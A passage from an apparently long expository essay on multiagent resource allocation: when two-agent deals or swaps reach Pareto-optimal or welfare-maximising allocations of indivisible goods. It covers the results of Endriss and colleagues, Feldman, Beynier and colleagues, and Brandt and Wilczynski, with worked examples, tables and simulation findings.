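In each step the buyer gains 2 and pays 1.5, while the seller loses 1 and receives 1.5, so both are better off by 0.5. Only agent 1 needs cash at the start, and it gets all of it back. Endriss and colleagues prove that one-item transfers with payments always reach the highest total utility when utilities are additive. If the total is below its maximum, some agent must hold a good that another agent values more, and the two can agree on a price.

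### Almost any deal can be the only way forward

The ring makes one deal unavoidable, but Endriss and colleagues prove that nearly every deal is unavoidable for some preferences. A deal $\delta = (A, A')$ is independently decomposable if it consists of two deals with no agent in common. If $\delta$ is not independently decomposable, then whatever the agents and goods, there are utility functions for which every sequence of acceptable deals from $A$ to an optimal allocation includes $\delta$. This holds for deals with side payments if the goal is maximal total utility, for Pareto-improving deals if the goal is Pareto optimality, and for equitable deals if the goal is maximal egalitarian welfare. Sandholm had already proved the version with side payments for the allocation of tasks.

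After the first part of an independently decomposable deal, some agents have their new bundles and the rest still have their old ones. So $\delta$ is independently decomposable exactly when there is an allocation $B$, different from both $A$ and $A'$, in which each agent $i$ holds either $A(i)$ or $A'(i)$.

The theorem has to exclude these deals because agents can always do without them. If the whole deal raises total utility, at least one of its parts does too. If the whole deal is Pareto-improving, neither part hurts anyone and at least one part helps someone. If the whole deal is equitable, so is the part that contains the worst-off party. In each case the agents can start with an acceptable part, and the convergence theorems guarantee they will reach an optimum from there.

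The proof needs only utilities of 0 and 1. Choose one agent $j$ whose bundle changes in the deal, and define

$$u_i(R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R = A'(i), \text{ or if } R = A(i) \text{ and } i \neq j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every agent is content with its new bundle, every agent except $j$ is equally content with its old one, and no agent is content with any other bundle. Because $\delta$ is not independently decomposable, any third allocation gives at least one agent a bundle that is neither its old one nor its new one. With $n$ agents, the possibilities are as follows.

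| Allocation | Utilities | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A'$ | everyone has 1 | $n$ | 1 |
| $A$ | $j$ has 0, everyone else has 1 | $n-1$ | 0 |
| Any other | at least one agent has 0 | at most $n-1$ | 0 |

All three results follow from this table.

- With side payments, a deal is acceptable only if it raises the total. From $A$, only $\delta$ does.
- Every Pareto-improving deal also raises the total, so no deal except $\delta$ can qualify. It does qualify, since $j$ gains and nobody loses.
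- Every equitable deal is a leximin improvement, and only $A'$ ranks above $A$ under leximin. The deal $\delta$ is equitable because it raises the lowest utility among the parties from 0 to 1.

In each case $A'$ is the only optimal allocation, and the agents have to reach it in one step. Planning ahead does not help them, because they have only one acceptable deal. The table also covers Lorenz improvements, because every Pareto-improving deal is a Lorenz improvement and every Lorenz improvement is a leximin improvement.

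Each part of a decomposable deal involves at least two agents, so the whole deal involves at least four. With three agents and two goods, there are nine allocations and therefore 72 possible deals, none of which is decomposable. A negotiation protocol that rules out even one of these deals cannot guarantee an optimum for all preferences.

Applying the construction to the ring, with agent 1 as $j$, gives a harder version of the original problem. Agent 1 wants only b. Agent 2 is content with either b or c alone, and agent 3 with either c or a alone. The utilities start at (0, 1, 1), and this time money does not help. Agent 1 would pay at most 1 for b, and agent 2 would need more than 1 to give b up, because it would then have nothing it can use. In the additive ring, agent 1 could pay for the first trade out of the temporary surplus from holding both a and b, but here a and b together are worth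 nothing to it.

### Exceptions to the necessity theorem

These utility functions are odd because an agent that is content with b becomes discontented if it also receives c. This raises the question of whether the theorem still holds when utilities are monotonic, meaning that additional goods never make an agent worse off.

With side payments, the deal $\delta$ can be necessary even when extra goods always make a bundle worth more. Endriss and colleagues value every bundle at the number of goods in it, and add a small bonus $\varepsilon$, with $0 < \varepsilon < 1$, to exactly those bundles that were worth 1 before. The number of goods is the same in every allocation, so only the bonuses change the total. At $A'$ all $n$ agents receive the bonus, and in every other allocation at most $n-1$ do. Again $\delta$ is the only deal that raises the total.

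Endriss and colleagues reuse these functions for Pareto-improving deals without money, but the argument fails there. An agent that ends up with fewer goods loses utility, so it would reject $\delta$. Other monotonic functions cannot repair the claim in general, because it is false for some deals. Suppose agent 1 gives $r_1$ to agent 2 and $r_2$ to agent 3. The deal is not independently decomposable, since agent 1 takes part in both transfers. If it is Pareto-improving, agent 1 loses nothing by giving up both goods, so under monotonicity it also loses nothing by giving up one. At least one of the recipients gains, and agent 1 can make that transfer first, so the combined deal is never necessary. The claim holds for deals in which every agent gives as many goods as it receives, such as swaps and cyclic deals, because no agent's bundle shrinks.

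For equitable deals, Endriss and colleagues state no monotonic version, since the functions with the bonus give little information about who is worst off. A fully general version cannot exist, as the same deal shows. If the combined deal is equitable, the party who was worst off before it must be one of the recipients, because agent 1 only gives and cannot gain. Agent 1 can then make only the transfer to that recipient, and this smaller deal is also equitable.

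Another exception arises when every bundle with at least one good in it is worth more than an empty one. Without money, no agent would then give away everything it has for nothing, so a deal that requires this is never necessary for reaching a Pareto-optimal allocation.

None of these exceptions makes two-agent deals sufficient. The utilities in the original ring are monotonic and even additive, and the example still holds if each agent values the third good at 0.5 instead of 0. The theorem covers many more deals, but for some of them it relies on preferences that hardly anyone has. The ring is more worrying in this respect, because it is easy to imagine people who like a neighbour's things somewhat better than their own.

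Raising the limit on the number of agents per deal may also help less than one would hope. Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, constructs cases in which $k$ agents can complete a reallocation in a single deal, but no sequence of acceptable deals among at most $k-2$ agents can achieve it. Deals among $k-1$ agents can, but only after exponentially many steps.

### Grading allocations by the size of the ring

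An allocation that no two-agent deal can improve is still better than one that such a deal can improve, so it is useful to have grades between this standard and full efficiency. Beynier, Bouveret and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, define such a scale for additive utilities. They call an allocation cycle-optimal for $N$ and $M$ if it cannot be improved by a deal in which up to $N$ agents form a ring and each passes at most $M$ of its goods to the next. An improvement must benefit every agent in the ring in one version of the standard, and at least one agent without hurting any in the other. Swaps are the case $N=2$, $M=1$. The standard becomes more demanding as either number grows. For example, the starting allocation in a ring of ten agents is cycle-optimal for $N=9$ but not for $N=10$.

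Searching through all these deals takes time on the order of $n^{N+1}(1+m)^{NM}$ for $n$ agents and $m$ goods, so it is feasible only if $N$ and $M$ are small. For rings in which each agent passes a single good, however, Beynier and colleagues found a faster method based on a different way of allocating goods.

In a picking sequence, agents pick goods in a fixed order, such as 1, 2, 2, 1, each taking its favourite among those that remain. An allocation is sequenceable if some order of turns produces it. Beynier and colleagues prove that an allocation is sequenceable exactly when there is no ring of agents, of any length, in which every agent would gain by passing on one good and receiving another.

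For one direction, suppose there is such a ring, and consider the first of its goods that anyone picks. The agent that picked it preferred another good in the ring that was still available. Agents in a picking sequence always take their favourite remaining good, so no picking sequence can have produced this allocation. In the example with a, b and c, whichever agent went first would have taken its neighbour's good instead of its own.

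For the other direction, we try to reconstruct the order of turns. We look for an agent that holds its favourite among all the goods, give it the first turn, set that good aside and repeat with the rest. If we can set aside every good this way, the turns form a picking sequence. If we get stuck, no agent holds its favourite among the goods that are left. We then start from any agent that holds one of these goods and move to the agent that holds its favourite among them. That agent also prefers a good held by someone else, so we can continue in the same way. Because there are finitely many agents, we eventually return to one already visited, which closes a ring in which everybody gains. The check takes time proportional to at most $n \times m^2$, even though it covers rings of every length.

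Every Pareto-optimal allocation is sequenceable, because an improving ring would be a Pareto-improving deal. The reverse is not true, as a small example from Beynier and colleagues demonstrates:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

If the order is 1, 2, 2, agent 1 takes good 1 and agent 2 gets the other two, with utilities (5, 3). No exchange of one good for one good helps both agents, but if agent 1 trades good 1 for goods 2 and 3, the utilities become (6, 8). Deals can therefore involve too few agents or too few goods, and allowing more of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. The first ring needs all three agents, however many goods two of them might exchange. Here two agents are enough, but no ring of single goods achieves the improvement.

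The example depends on agent 1's willingness to give up its favourite good for two lesser ones. An agent with lexicographic preferences would never do this, because it compares two bundles by the best good that is in only one of them. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (Coreno and Feng, 2024) shows that under a somewhat broader class, the conditionally lexicographic preferences, an allocation without improving single-good rings is always Pareto-efficient. It also shows that no larger class containing this one has the same property.

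Beynier and colleagues also measured how common the different grades are by classifying all 6,561 allocations in each of 50 random instances with three agents and eight goods. Most allocations met none of the fairness standards they tested and permitted a swap that would have benefited two agents. Swap-optimal and sequenceable allocations were more common among envy-free allocations, but envy-freeness does not guarantee either property. In one of their examples, every agent likes its own share best, but two of them would both gain from a swap.

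### When a rule decides instead of the agents

Pairs matter more when agents report their preferences to a central rule that decides who gets what. Economists usually study this for agents who each own one object, want exactly one, and rank all objects without ties. An allocation is pair-efficient if no two agents would both gain by swapping the objects they received. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) notes that such an allocation need not be Pareto-efficient, even if no object goes to waste, because an improvement may require a cycle of three or more agents. The starting allocation in the ring is an example.

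A rule, however, has to produce an allocation for every possible combination of rankings. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, shows that only one rule, known as top trading cycles, meets three requirements: the result is always pair-efficient, no agent receives an object it likes less than its own, and no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking. Under this rule, each agent points to the owner of its favourite object, possibly itself. At least one closed ring must form. The agents in a ring pass their objects around it and leave, and the others repeat the procedure with the remaining objects. The result is always Pareto-efficient. Because the rings can have any length, meeting the three requirements can take exchanges among many agents, even though pair-efficiency concerns only pairs.

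Ekici and Yenmez show that a rule limited to rings of at most $s$ agents, where $s$ is smaller than the number of agents, cannot both reward honest reports and meet some weak requirements. One of these requirements is that two agents who each like the other's object best should always exchange them.

For $s = 2$, a closely related conflict appears even when honesty is not in question. Suppose three agents in a ring each rank the next agent's object first, the third agent's object second and their own last. If only pairs may trade, at least one agent keeps its own object. If agents 1 and 2 trade, agent 2 gets its second choice but would prefer agent 3's object, and agent 3 would prefer agent 2's original object to its own. Agents 2 and 3 would therefore both have done better to trade with each other. The same problem arises whichever pair trades, and if nobody trades, any pair would gain by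 trading. A three-way exchange avoids the problem by giving every agent its first choice.

These results concern what a designer can require of a rule. They don't help agents who are already at the starting allocation of a ring and can trade only in pairs, because those agents have no rule to move them to another allocation.

### Divisible goods and the role of money

Economists had studied the gap between pairwise and full efficiency much earlier, for divisible goods. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation $t$-wise optimal if no group of $t$ traders can reallocate what its members hold so that some gain and none lose. Pairwise optimality is the case $t=2$.

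Making goods divisible does not guarantee that two-agent deals reach efficiency, as their example shows. Three traders each hold one unit of their favourite good, which they value at 2 per unit, and one unit of their second favourite, which they value at 1 per unit. Each holds none of the third good and has no use for it.

| | Holds of goods 1, 2, 3 | Value per unit of goods 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
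| Trader 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Trader 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Trader 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Trader 1 would like more of good 1, which only trader 3 can supply, but trader 1 can offer only good 2 in return, and trader 3 does not want it. The other two pairs face the same obstacle. If all three trade at once, each can give up a small amount $\varepsilon$ of its second favourite good for the same amount of its favourite, and each gains $2\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \varepsilon$. This exchange has the same structure as the earlier ring, but here the goods are infinitely divisible.

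The zeros in the left-hand column cause the problem, which would remain if those in the right-hand column were small positive numbers. Two older theorems identify holdings for which pairwise optimality does imply Pareto optimality. In 1968 Trout Rader showed that it is enough for one trader to hold some of every good, since that trader can act as a middleman for everybody else. In 1973 Allan Feldman showed that it is also enough for there to be one good that everybody holds and values.

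The reasoning behind Feldman's theorem is worth following, because it shows exactly where divisibility comes in. Call the common good salt. Every holder of some other good, say cloth, has a rate at which it would just be willing to exchange a little cloth for a little salt. If two holders had different rates, the one with the lower rate could sell the other a little cloth, and both would gain. At a pairwise optimum, therefore, all holders of cloth have the same rate, which serves as its price in salt. Traders without cloth value it at no more than this price, or they would buy some. Every good has a price in this way. Now consider any reallocation, among any number of traders, that hurts nobody. At these prices, each trader's new holdings must be worth at least as much as its old ones, and strictly more if the trader gains. But the goods have only changed hands, so their total value is the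 same as before. Hence nobody gains, and the allocation is Pareto-optimal. (The proof also requires smooth utilities for which a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either, along with some technical conditions.)

Goldman and Starr extend both theorems to larger groups. If some trader holds all but at most $t-2$ of the goods, or if all but at most $t-2$ traders hold some particular good, then $t$-wise optimality implies Pareto optimality. If the middleman lacks one good, for example, deals among three traders are enough. They also prove that if $t$-wise optimality does not guarantee Pareto optimality for some pattern of holdings, then for some preferences the holdings are $t$-wise optimal but a group of $t+1$ traders can improve on them. They found no condition that was both necessary and sufficient for $t$-wise optimality to imply Pareto optimality.

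It would be convenient if these theorems also applied to goods that cannot be split. The first obstacle is that a good that exists only once cannot be in everyone's hands, so Feldman's condition makes no sense unless there are several copies of something. Suppose, then, that each agent in the original ring also holds one token, which is worth the same amount $v$ to everybody. Whether this helps depends on $v$:

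| Value of a token | Can agent 1 buy b from agent 2 with its token? |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No, agent 2 would lose 1 and receive only 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Yes, both gain 0.5 |
| 10 | No, agent 1 would pay 10 for something worth 2 |

With tokens worth 1.5, the agents can complete the exchange around the ring in three two-agent deals, just as they did with side payments. With tokens worth 0.5 or 10, no two-agent deal is Pareto-improving, even though every agent holds a good that everyone values. Salt works in Feldman's proof because traders can weigh out an amount worth something between the buyer's value and the seller's, which they can't do with indivisible tokens.

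Perfectly divisible money removes that difficulty, and Ostroy and Starr argued in 1974 that a medium of exchange which everyone holds and accepts saves traders from having to know who else is trading and what they want. But money is not enough if the other goods are indivisible and the value of a bundle is not the sum of the values of its goods. In the necessity theorem's version of the ring, the agents have to carry out the rotation in one step, however much money they have. Two-agent deals could complete it if agents 1 and 3 swapped a and c, and agents 1 and 2 then swapped c and b, but the agents do not accept the first swap because it leaves every agent's utility unchanged and so creates no gain to share. No other two-agent deal from the starting allocation raises total utility either. Feldman's proof relies on trades of small amounts, which are impossible with indivisible goods. If an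 allocation of divisible goods meets the conditions of Feldman's theorem but is not Pareto-optimal, two traders value a small amount of some good differently, and both gain if one sells it to the other.

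## Preferences under which two-agent deals reach efficiency

Two-agent deals can reach efficient allocations of indivisible goods if agents have certain kinds of preferences. Only some of the known guarantees require money. Most hold for every sequence of acceptable deals, but some particular allocations can be reached only by a well-chosen sequence, or not at all.

### Additive utilities with side payments

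If utilities are additive, total utility is a sum over goods, in which each good counts at its value to whoever holds it. With $h_A(r)$ for the holder of good $r$ in allocation $A$,

$$sw_u(A) = \sum_r u_{h_A(r)}(\{r\}).$$

The agents can therefore treat each good as a separate sale, so one-item transfers with payments, made in any order, reach the highest total utility, as Endriss and colleagues prove.

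The argument breaks down as soon as goods affect each other's value. In the following example agent 1 starts with both goods:

| | $r_1$ only | $r_2$ only | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Agent 2 should have both goods, since that raises the total from 7 to 8. But moving only $r_1$ lowers the total to 6, and moving only $r_2$ lowers it to 5, so no price makes either transfer acceptable to both agents. They need a two-agent deal that moves both goods at once, for example at a price of 7.5.

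Additivity can be relaxed very slightly, to modularity. A modular utility function is additive apart from a constant, so the empty bundle may have a value other than 0. The constant never affects a deal. Endriss and colleagues report a 2005 result by Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet that the modular functions are a maximal class for one-item transfers with payments. If agents may have any modular function and also at least one non-modular function, they can get stuck below the highest total utility.

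It is not hard to see why. If a function is not modular, there are two goods $a$ and $b$ whose joint contribution to some bundle $R$ differs from the sum of their separate contributions, by an amount $s$. Let agent 1 have this function. Let agent 2 have an additive one with a huge negative value for every good in $R$ and a huge positive value for every good other than $a$, $b$ and those in $R$. Then agent 1 should clearly hold $R$ and agent 2 the rest, and only $a$ and $b$ are in question. Agent 2's values for these two goods can be chosen freely. Here is a choice that causes trouble when $s$ is 6 (the goods complement each other) and one for when $s$ is −6 (they are partly redundant):

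| Agent 1 holds $R$ and | Change in total, $s = 6$ | Change in total, $s = -6$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | −2 | 2 |
| $b$ | −2 | 3 |
| both | 2 | −1 |

In the first case, agents who start with "neither" lose by moving just one good, although they would gain by moving both. In the second, if agent 1 starts with $a$, the agents stay at 2, although a swap would take them to 3.

Modular functions are maximal, but one-item transfers with payments also maximise total utility for some agents whose utilities are not modular. Suppose the goods are identical mugs, and each further mug is worth less to an agent than the one before. Whenever the total could be higher, some agent values their last mug less than another agent would value one more, so moving that mug raises the total. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers such agents together with all the modular ones.

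The other extension that Endriss and colleagues report allows some synergy between goods. Suppose the goods are divided into blocks of at most $k$, the same blocks for every agent, and each agent's utility is the sum of its utilities from the blocks. Then deals that each move at most $k$ goods are enough to maximise total utility, again in any order. The proof is the same as before, with blocks in place of goods.

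This limits the number of goods per deal, but it doesn't limit deals to two agents. Suppose agent 1 has a left shoe and agent 2 has the matching right shoe, each worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the other owner. Agent 3 values the pair at 5 and a single shoe at 0. No two-agent deal raises the total value, so agent 3 has to buy from both owners at once. In general, a deal that moves $k$ goods and does not split into independent parts can involve up to $k+1$ agents.

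### 0-1 utilities without money

Even without payment, agents with 0-1 utilities have no reason to keep a good they do not need, because it is worth exactly 0 to them. If total utility is below its maximum, some agent holds a good that only others need, and can give it to one of them without losing utility. Endriss and colleagues conclude that any sequence of Pareto-improving one-item transfers ends at the highest total utility, which is the number of goods that at least one agent needs. They have in mind software agents that need certain resources to carry out a plan.

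This result is stronger than the usual one for deals without money, which guarantees only Pareto optimality. With 0-1 utilities the two standards coincide. The process also takes at most as many gifts as there are goods, because a good never moves again once it reaches someone who needs it. But the gifts don't depend on who already has a lot, so the outcome need not be Lorenz-optimal.

The result depends on agents using only two values, one of them 0. It can fail with the values 0, 1 and 2, as in the three-agent ring, where no two-agent deal is Pareto-improving.

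### Swaps and single-peaked rankings

The other main positive result concerns housing markets, in which each agent owns one good, wants exactly one, and ranks all the goods without ties. The only possible two-agent deal is a swap, which the agents accept if both gain. *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation* (Damamme, Beynier and colleagues, 2015) proved that any sequence of such swaps ends at a Pareto-optimal assignment if the rankings are single-peaked.

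Rankings are single-peaked if the goods can be placed along a line, the same line for everyone, so that each agent likes goods less and less as one moves away from its favourite in either direction. For example, someone whose ideal T-shirt size is M prefers L to XL, but may rank S above or below L. The agents do not need to know the line, or even that there is one.

Swaps are enough, for the following reason. Suppose no two agents want to swap, but the assignment is not Pareto-optimal. Then there is a ring of agents in which everyone would gain by receiving the previous agent's good. The shortest such ring must have at least three agents.

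1. No agent in the ring prefers any good in it to its own, except the one that it is due to receive. If it did, it could take that other good instead, and the ring could close without some of its members. That would make a shorter ring, or a swap.
2. So among the goods in the ring, each agent's favourite is the good it is due to receive and its second choice is its own. These two must be neighbours on the line (ignoring goods outside the ring), because a single-peaked ranking would place anything between them ahead of the second choice.
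3. Every good in the ring is therefore a neighbour of the good before it and of the good after it. But the leftmost good has only one neighbour, so the ring cannot exist.

Damamme and colleagues also start from a shortest ring, but use a different property of single-peaked rankings: among any three goods, there is one that no agent likes least of the three. Among T-shirts, this is the one in the middle. Their proof needs only this property of the rankings, so the result holds whenever they have it, whether or not a line exists. The three-agent ring lacks this property because each of its three goods is some agent's least favourite.

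Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2019), in *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets*, add that the single-peaked rankings are maximal in the same sense as modular utilities. If agents may have any ranking that is single-peaked on a given line, and at least one that is not, they can get stuck. One odd agent out of three is enough:

| | Holds | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | M | S, M, L |
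| Agent 2 | S | L, S, M |
| Agent 3 | L | M, L, S |

Agent 2 likes both extremes better than the middle. No pair wants to swap, although a three-way exchange would give everyone their first choice.

With ten goods, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked on a given line, so we should not expect single-peaked rankings without a good reason, such as agents ranking the goods by size or distance. Beynier and colleagues searched PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found no single-peaked dataset with more than five agents, which is a real weakness of the condition. However, agents can still reach efficiency when the condition fails. Beynier and colleagues give an example of three agents whose rankings are not single-peaked on any line but who reach a Pareto-optimal assignment from every starting point.

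### Rebuilding longer rings from swaps

Since swaps always reach some Pareto-optimal assignment, it is natural to ask which ones. Take four agents with T-shirts:

| | Holds | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | S | L, M, XL, S |
| Agent 2 | M | L, M, XL, S |
| Agent 3 | L | XL, L, M, S |
| Agent 4 | XL | S, M, L, XL |

Under top trading cycles, where each agent points to the owner of its favourite good, agents 1, 3 and 4 form a cycle. Agent 1 gets L, agent 3 gets XL and agent 4 gets S. Agent 2 also wants L, but has to keep M.

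Sophie Bade designed the Crawler for single-peaked rankings. Like top trading cycles, it produces a Pareto-optimal result, leaves nobody worse off, and lets nobody gain by lying. It lines up the agents in the order of the goods they hold and checks them from left to right, stopping at the first agent whose favourite is its own good or one further left. That agent takes its favourite and leaves. If the good was further left, its owner and every agent in between each receive the good of the next agent to the right. The procedure then repeats with the remaining agents and goods.

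In the example, it passes over agents 1, 2 and 3 and stops at agent 4, who takes S. Agents 1, 2 and 3 receive M, L and XL, respectively, and keep them in the later rounds. So this time agent 2 gets L, and agent 1 has to settle for M.

Left to themselves, the agents can make only three different sequences of swaps:

| Swaps, in order | Final shirts of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4, then 1 and 3 | L, M, XL, S |
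| 3 and 4, then 1 and 4 | L, M, XL, S |
| 3 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4 | M, L, XL, S |

The first two sequences reproduce top trading cycles and the third reproduces the Crawler. If agents 3 and 4 trade first, agent 4 is left with L, which then goes to whichever of agents 1 and 2 meets agent 4 next.

Beynier and colleagues prove that swaps can always reproduce both procedures when rankings are single-peaked. For the Crawler, the agent who moves left trades with each agent along the way, as agent 4 did in the last sequence. Each trade moves that agent closer to its favourite good and gives its partner the next good to the right, which the partner wants because its own favourite lies on that side. For top trading cycles, everyone in a ring can have their favourite among the ring's goods, so no other way of dividing those goods among them is Pareto-optimal. Swaps within the ring must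 therefore end at that allocation, whatever their order.

This is a weaker guarantee than convergence. Some sequence of swaps leads to the result of top trading cycles, but agents who swap as they please may reach a different allocation, so someone would have to work out the right sequence and make sure everyone follows it. The only clear advantage over running the procedure directly is that each exchange involves only two agents and so is less likely to fall through.

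Swaps between two agents cannot reach some other Pareto-optimal assignments at all. In another example from Beynier and colleagues, restated here with shirts, agents 1, 2 and 3 hold L, M and S. Agents 1 and 2 both rank S first, then M, then L. Agent 3 ranks M first, then L, then S. The only assignment that makes everyone better off gives M to agent 1, S to agent 2 and L to agent 3. But the agents can make only one swap before no further swap benefits both sides. If agents 1 and 3 swap, agent 2 gains nothing, and if agents 2 and 3 swap, agent 1 gains nothing. Both results are Pareto-optimal.

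Swaps also lose the protection against dishonesty that both procedures offer. Suppose the shirts and rankings are as follows:

| | Holds | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | L | M, L, S |
| Agent 2 | S | M, L, S |
| Agent 3 | M | S, M, L |

If everyone accepts only swaps they like, agents 2 and 3 trade and agent 1 keeps shirt L. But agent 1 can first swap L for agent 2's S, even though it prefers L, and then swap S for agent 3's M. Agent 1 then gets its first choice, but agent 2 is worse off because it ends up with L instead of M.

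Beynier and colleagues show that if a rule chooses which pair meets next using only the record of earlier offers, it can't be both efficient and safe from manipulation. If every pair gets at least one chance to trade, manipulation pays in some cases. If some pair never gets a chance, the group may miss an obvious improvement.

### How swaps perform on random rankings

Damamme and colleagues simulated swaps between agents whose rankings need not be single-peaked. They drew rankings at random, with all orders equally likely, and let randomly chosen pairs swap until no pair wanted to. About 75% of runs ended at a Pareto-optimal assignment with 10 agents, about half with 14, and almost none with 30 or more. Runs on real rankings of sushi (7 kinds) and T-shirts (9 kinds) did better than runs on random rankings. They suggest that this is because people's tastes are correlated. In the extreme case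 where everyone has the same ranking, every assignment is Pareto-optimal.

These figures make swaps look worse than they are, because they don't measure how far an assignment falls short of Pareto-optimality. One measure of the loss gives each agent $n$ points for its first choice, $n-1$ for its second, and so on down to 1. In 2,000 runs for each number of agents, swaps achieved on average more than 90% of the highest possible total. Also allowing three-agent exchanges added only about one percentage point with 10 or more agents.

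Swaps do much worse in the worst case, but they always secure more than half of the best total. When no pair wants to swap, at least one agent in every pair prefers its own good to the other's. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs therefore adds at least one point to the $n$ points that the agents have anyway, so the total is at least $n(n+1)/2$, while the maximum is at most $n^2$. Damamme and colleagues show that no procedure that lets agents keep what they have can guarantee a better fraction for large groups, even with rings of any length, because the starting point may already be Pareto-optimal and have a total close to half the maximum. No comparable limit exists for the worst-off agent, who may be left with its last choice when everyone could have had one of their top two.

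Beynier and colleagues ran larger simulations for single-peaked rankings, with 2 to 60 agents and 1,000 random cases for each number of agents. They drew the rankings in two ways. In the first, every single-peaked ranking was equally likely. In the second, they picked each agent's favourite good uniformly at random, then flipped coins to decide whether each next choice lay to the left or the right. The second method produces more varied rankings and led to about three times as many swaps.

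Average satisfaction was again high, at more than 90% of the optimum with the first method and more than 96% with the second. Swaps did slightly better than top trading cycles and the Crawler, and adding three-way exchanges made no significant difference. The worst-off agent did less well, and with the second method it typically got only about half the points that the best possible assignment would have given it. But when the agents with the lowest-ranked goods had priority in trading, the result was close to the optimum. Since the deals were still swaps, the problem was the order of trading, and correcting it requires someone who knows how badly off each agent is.

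The simulations also show the size of the rings that swaps replace. According to the fitted trends, the largest ring among 60 agents has about 26 members under top trading cycles and 36 under the Crawler with the more varied rankings, and about 14 and 16 with the other rankings. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, since they come from artificial rankings, but rings of this size would be hard to organise.

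### When the rankings are unrestricted

If rankings are not single-peaked, some sequences of swaps may end at a Pareto-optimal assignment and others may not. Brandt and Wilczynski (2024), in *On the Convergence of Swap Dynamics to Pareto-Optimal Matchings*, show that predicting this from the rankings and the starting assignment is computationally intractable. Deciding whether at least one sequence ends at a Pareto-optimal assignment is NP-complete, as Damamme and colleagues had suspected, and deciding whether all sequences do is co-NP-complete.

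The order of the swaps makes the problem difficult, because an early swap can use up a good that an agent needed for a later one. Checking whether a given assignment is Pareto-optimal is easy, and sequences are never very long. Each agent can move up at most $n-1$ places in its ranking and each swap moves two agents up, so there are at most $n(n-1)/2$ swaps.

In their proof, Brandt and Wilczynski build a housing market from a logical formula made up of clauses, each of which needs at least one true statement. One good has to travel along a line of agents, one for each clause, and an agent can pass it on only after acquiring a good that represents a statement in its clause. Once a good that represents "$x$ is true" has been used in this way, the good for "$x$ is false" can no longer reach any clause's agent. The travelling good therefore reaches the end of the line, and the group reaches its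 only Pareto-optimal assignment, exactly when some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies the whole formula.

The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular agent can obtain a particular good through swaps, or whether the group can reach a particular assignment. Damamme and colleagues had already shown that it is NP-complete to decide whether swaps can raise total points, or the worst-off agent's points, to a given level. Planning the swaps centrally is therefore generally impractical, and a group with a central planner would do better to use top trading cycles.

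Brandt and Wilczynski also study markets in which the "goods" are people with rankings of their own. In a marriage market, members of one group are paired with members of another, and in a roommate market anyone can be paired with anyone. If two people may exchange partners without their partners' consent, single-peaked rankings no longer help deals reach efficiency. For example, with two women and two men, both women may prefer one pairing and both men the other. The women then exchange partners, the men exchange them back, and this repeats forever.

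The guarantee returns under the stronger condition that each person has a position on a line and prefers closer partners, as with office mates who share a thermostat. When two people exchange partners and both gain, each new pair is closer together than the pair it replaces, so the total distance between partners falls and the process must eventually stop. Such rankings are also single-peaked, and a version of the shortest-ring argument shows that the process stops at a Pareto-optimal pairing.

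The guarantee disappears if the partners also have to agree. Every exchange is then a Pareto improvement, but fewer exchanges are acceptable. In one of Brandt and Wilczynski's examples, three women and three men on a line could all be with their first choice, but any exchange of partners between two couples would make at least one of the four people worse off.

### Two values for each agent

Agents in a housing market hold one good each. When agents can hold larger bundles and there is no money, the setting closest to the 0-1 case is one where each agent still has only two values for single goods, but the lower value is positive. Jin and Tao (2025) study additive utilities of this kind in *On Pareto-Optimal and Fair Allocations with Personalized Bi-Valued Utilities*. Agent $i$ values every good at either $a_i$ (a large good) or $b_i$ (a small good), with $a_i > b_i > 0$, and these values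 may differ between agents. Only the ratio $r_i = a_i/b_i$ matters for Pareto optimality, so we can scale agent $i$'s utilities to make a small good worth 1 and a large good worth $r_i$.

Jin and Tao prove that when all the ratios are whole numbers, agents can improve any allocation that is not Pareto-optimal through one of two kinds of exchange or a cyclic version of one of them.

- *A small good for a better use.* Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a good that is small for $i$ but large for $j$. In return it gets either a good that is large for $i$, or one that is small for both.
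- *Several small goods for a large one.* If $r_i > r_j$, agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a number $r_j$ of goods that are small for both, and gets one that is large for both. With ratios of 3 and 2, agent $i$ gives up two small goods for something worth 3, and agent $j$ breaks even.

Both are two-agent deals. In the cyclic versions, agent $j$ has nothing suitable to give agent $i$ directly, so it passes a large good to a third agent, who passes one to a fourth, and so on until some agent can compensate agent $i$. The proof considers an improvement that moves as few goods as possible. In such an improvement, no good goes from an agent for whom it is large to one for whom it is small, and no agent both receives and passes on a good that is small for both sides of the transfer, because a shortcut would work equally well. The only remaining possibilities are these two patterns.

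The cyclic versions are really needed, even if all agents have the same ratio. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 hold $a$, $b$ and $c$, with these values:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (holds $a$) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 (holds $b$) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 (holds $c$) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

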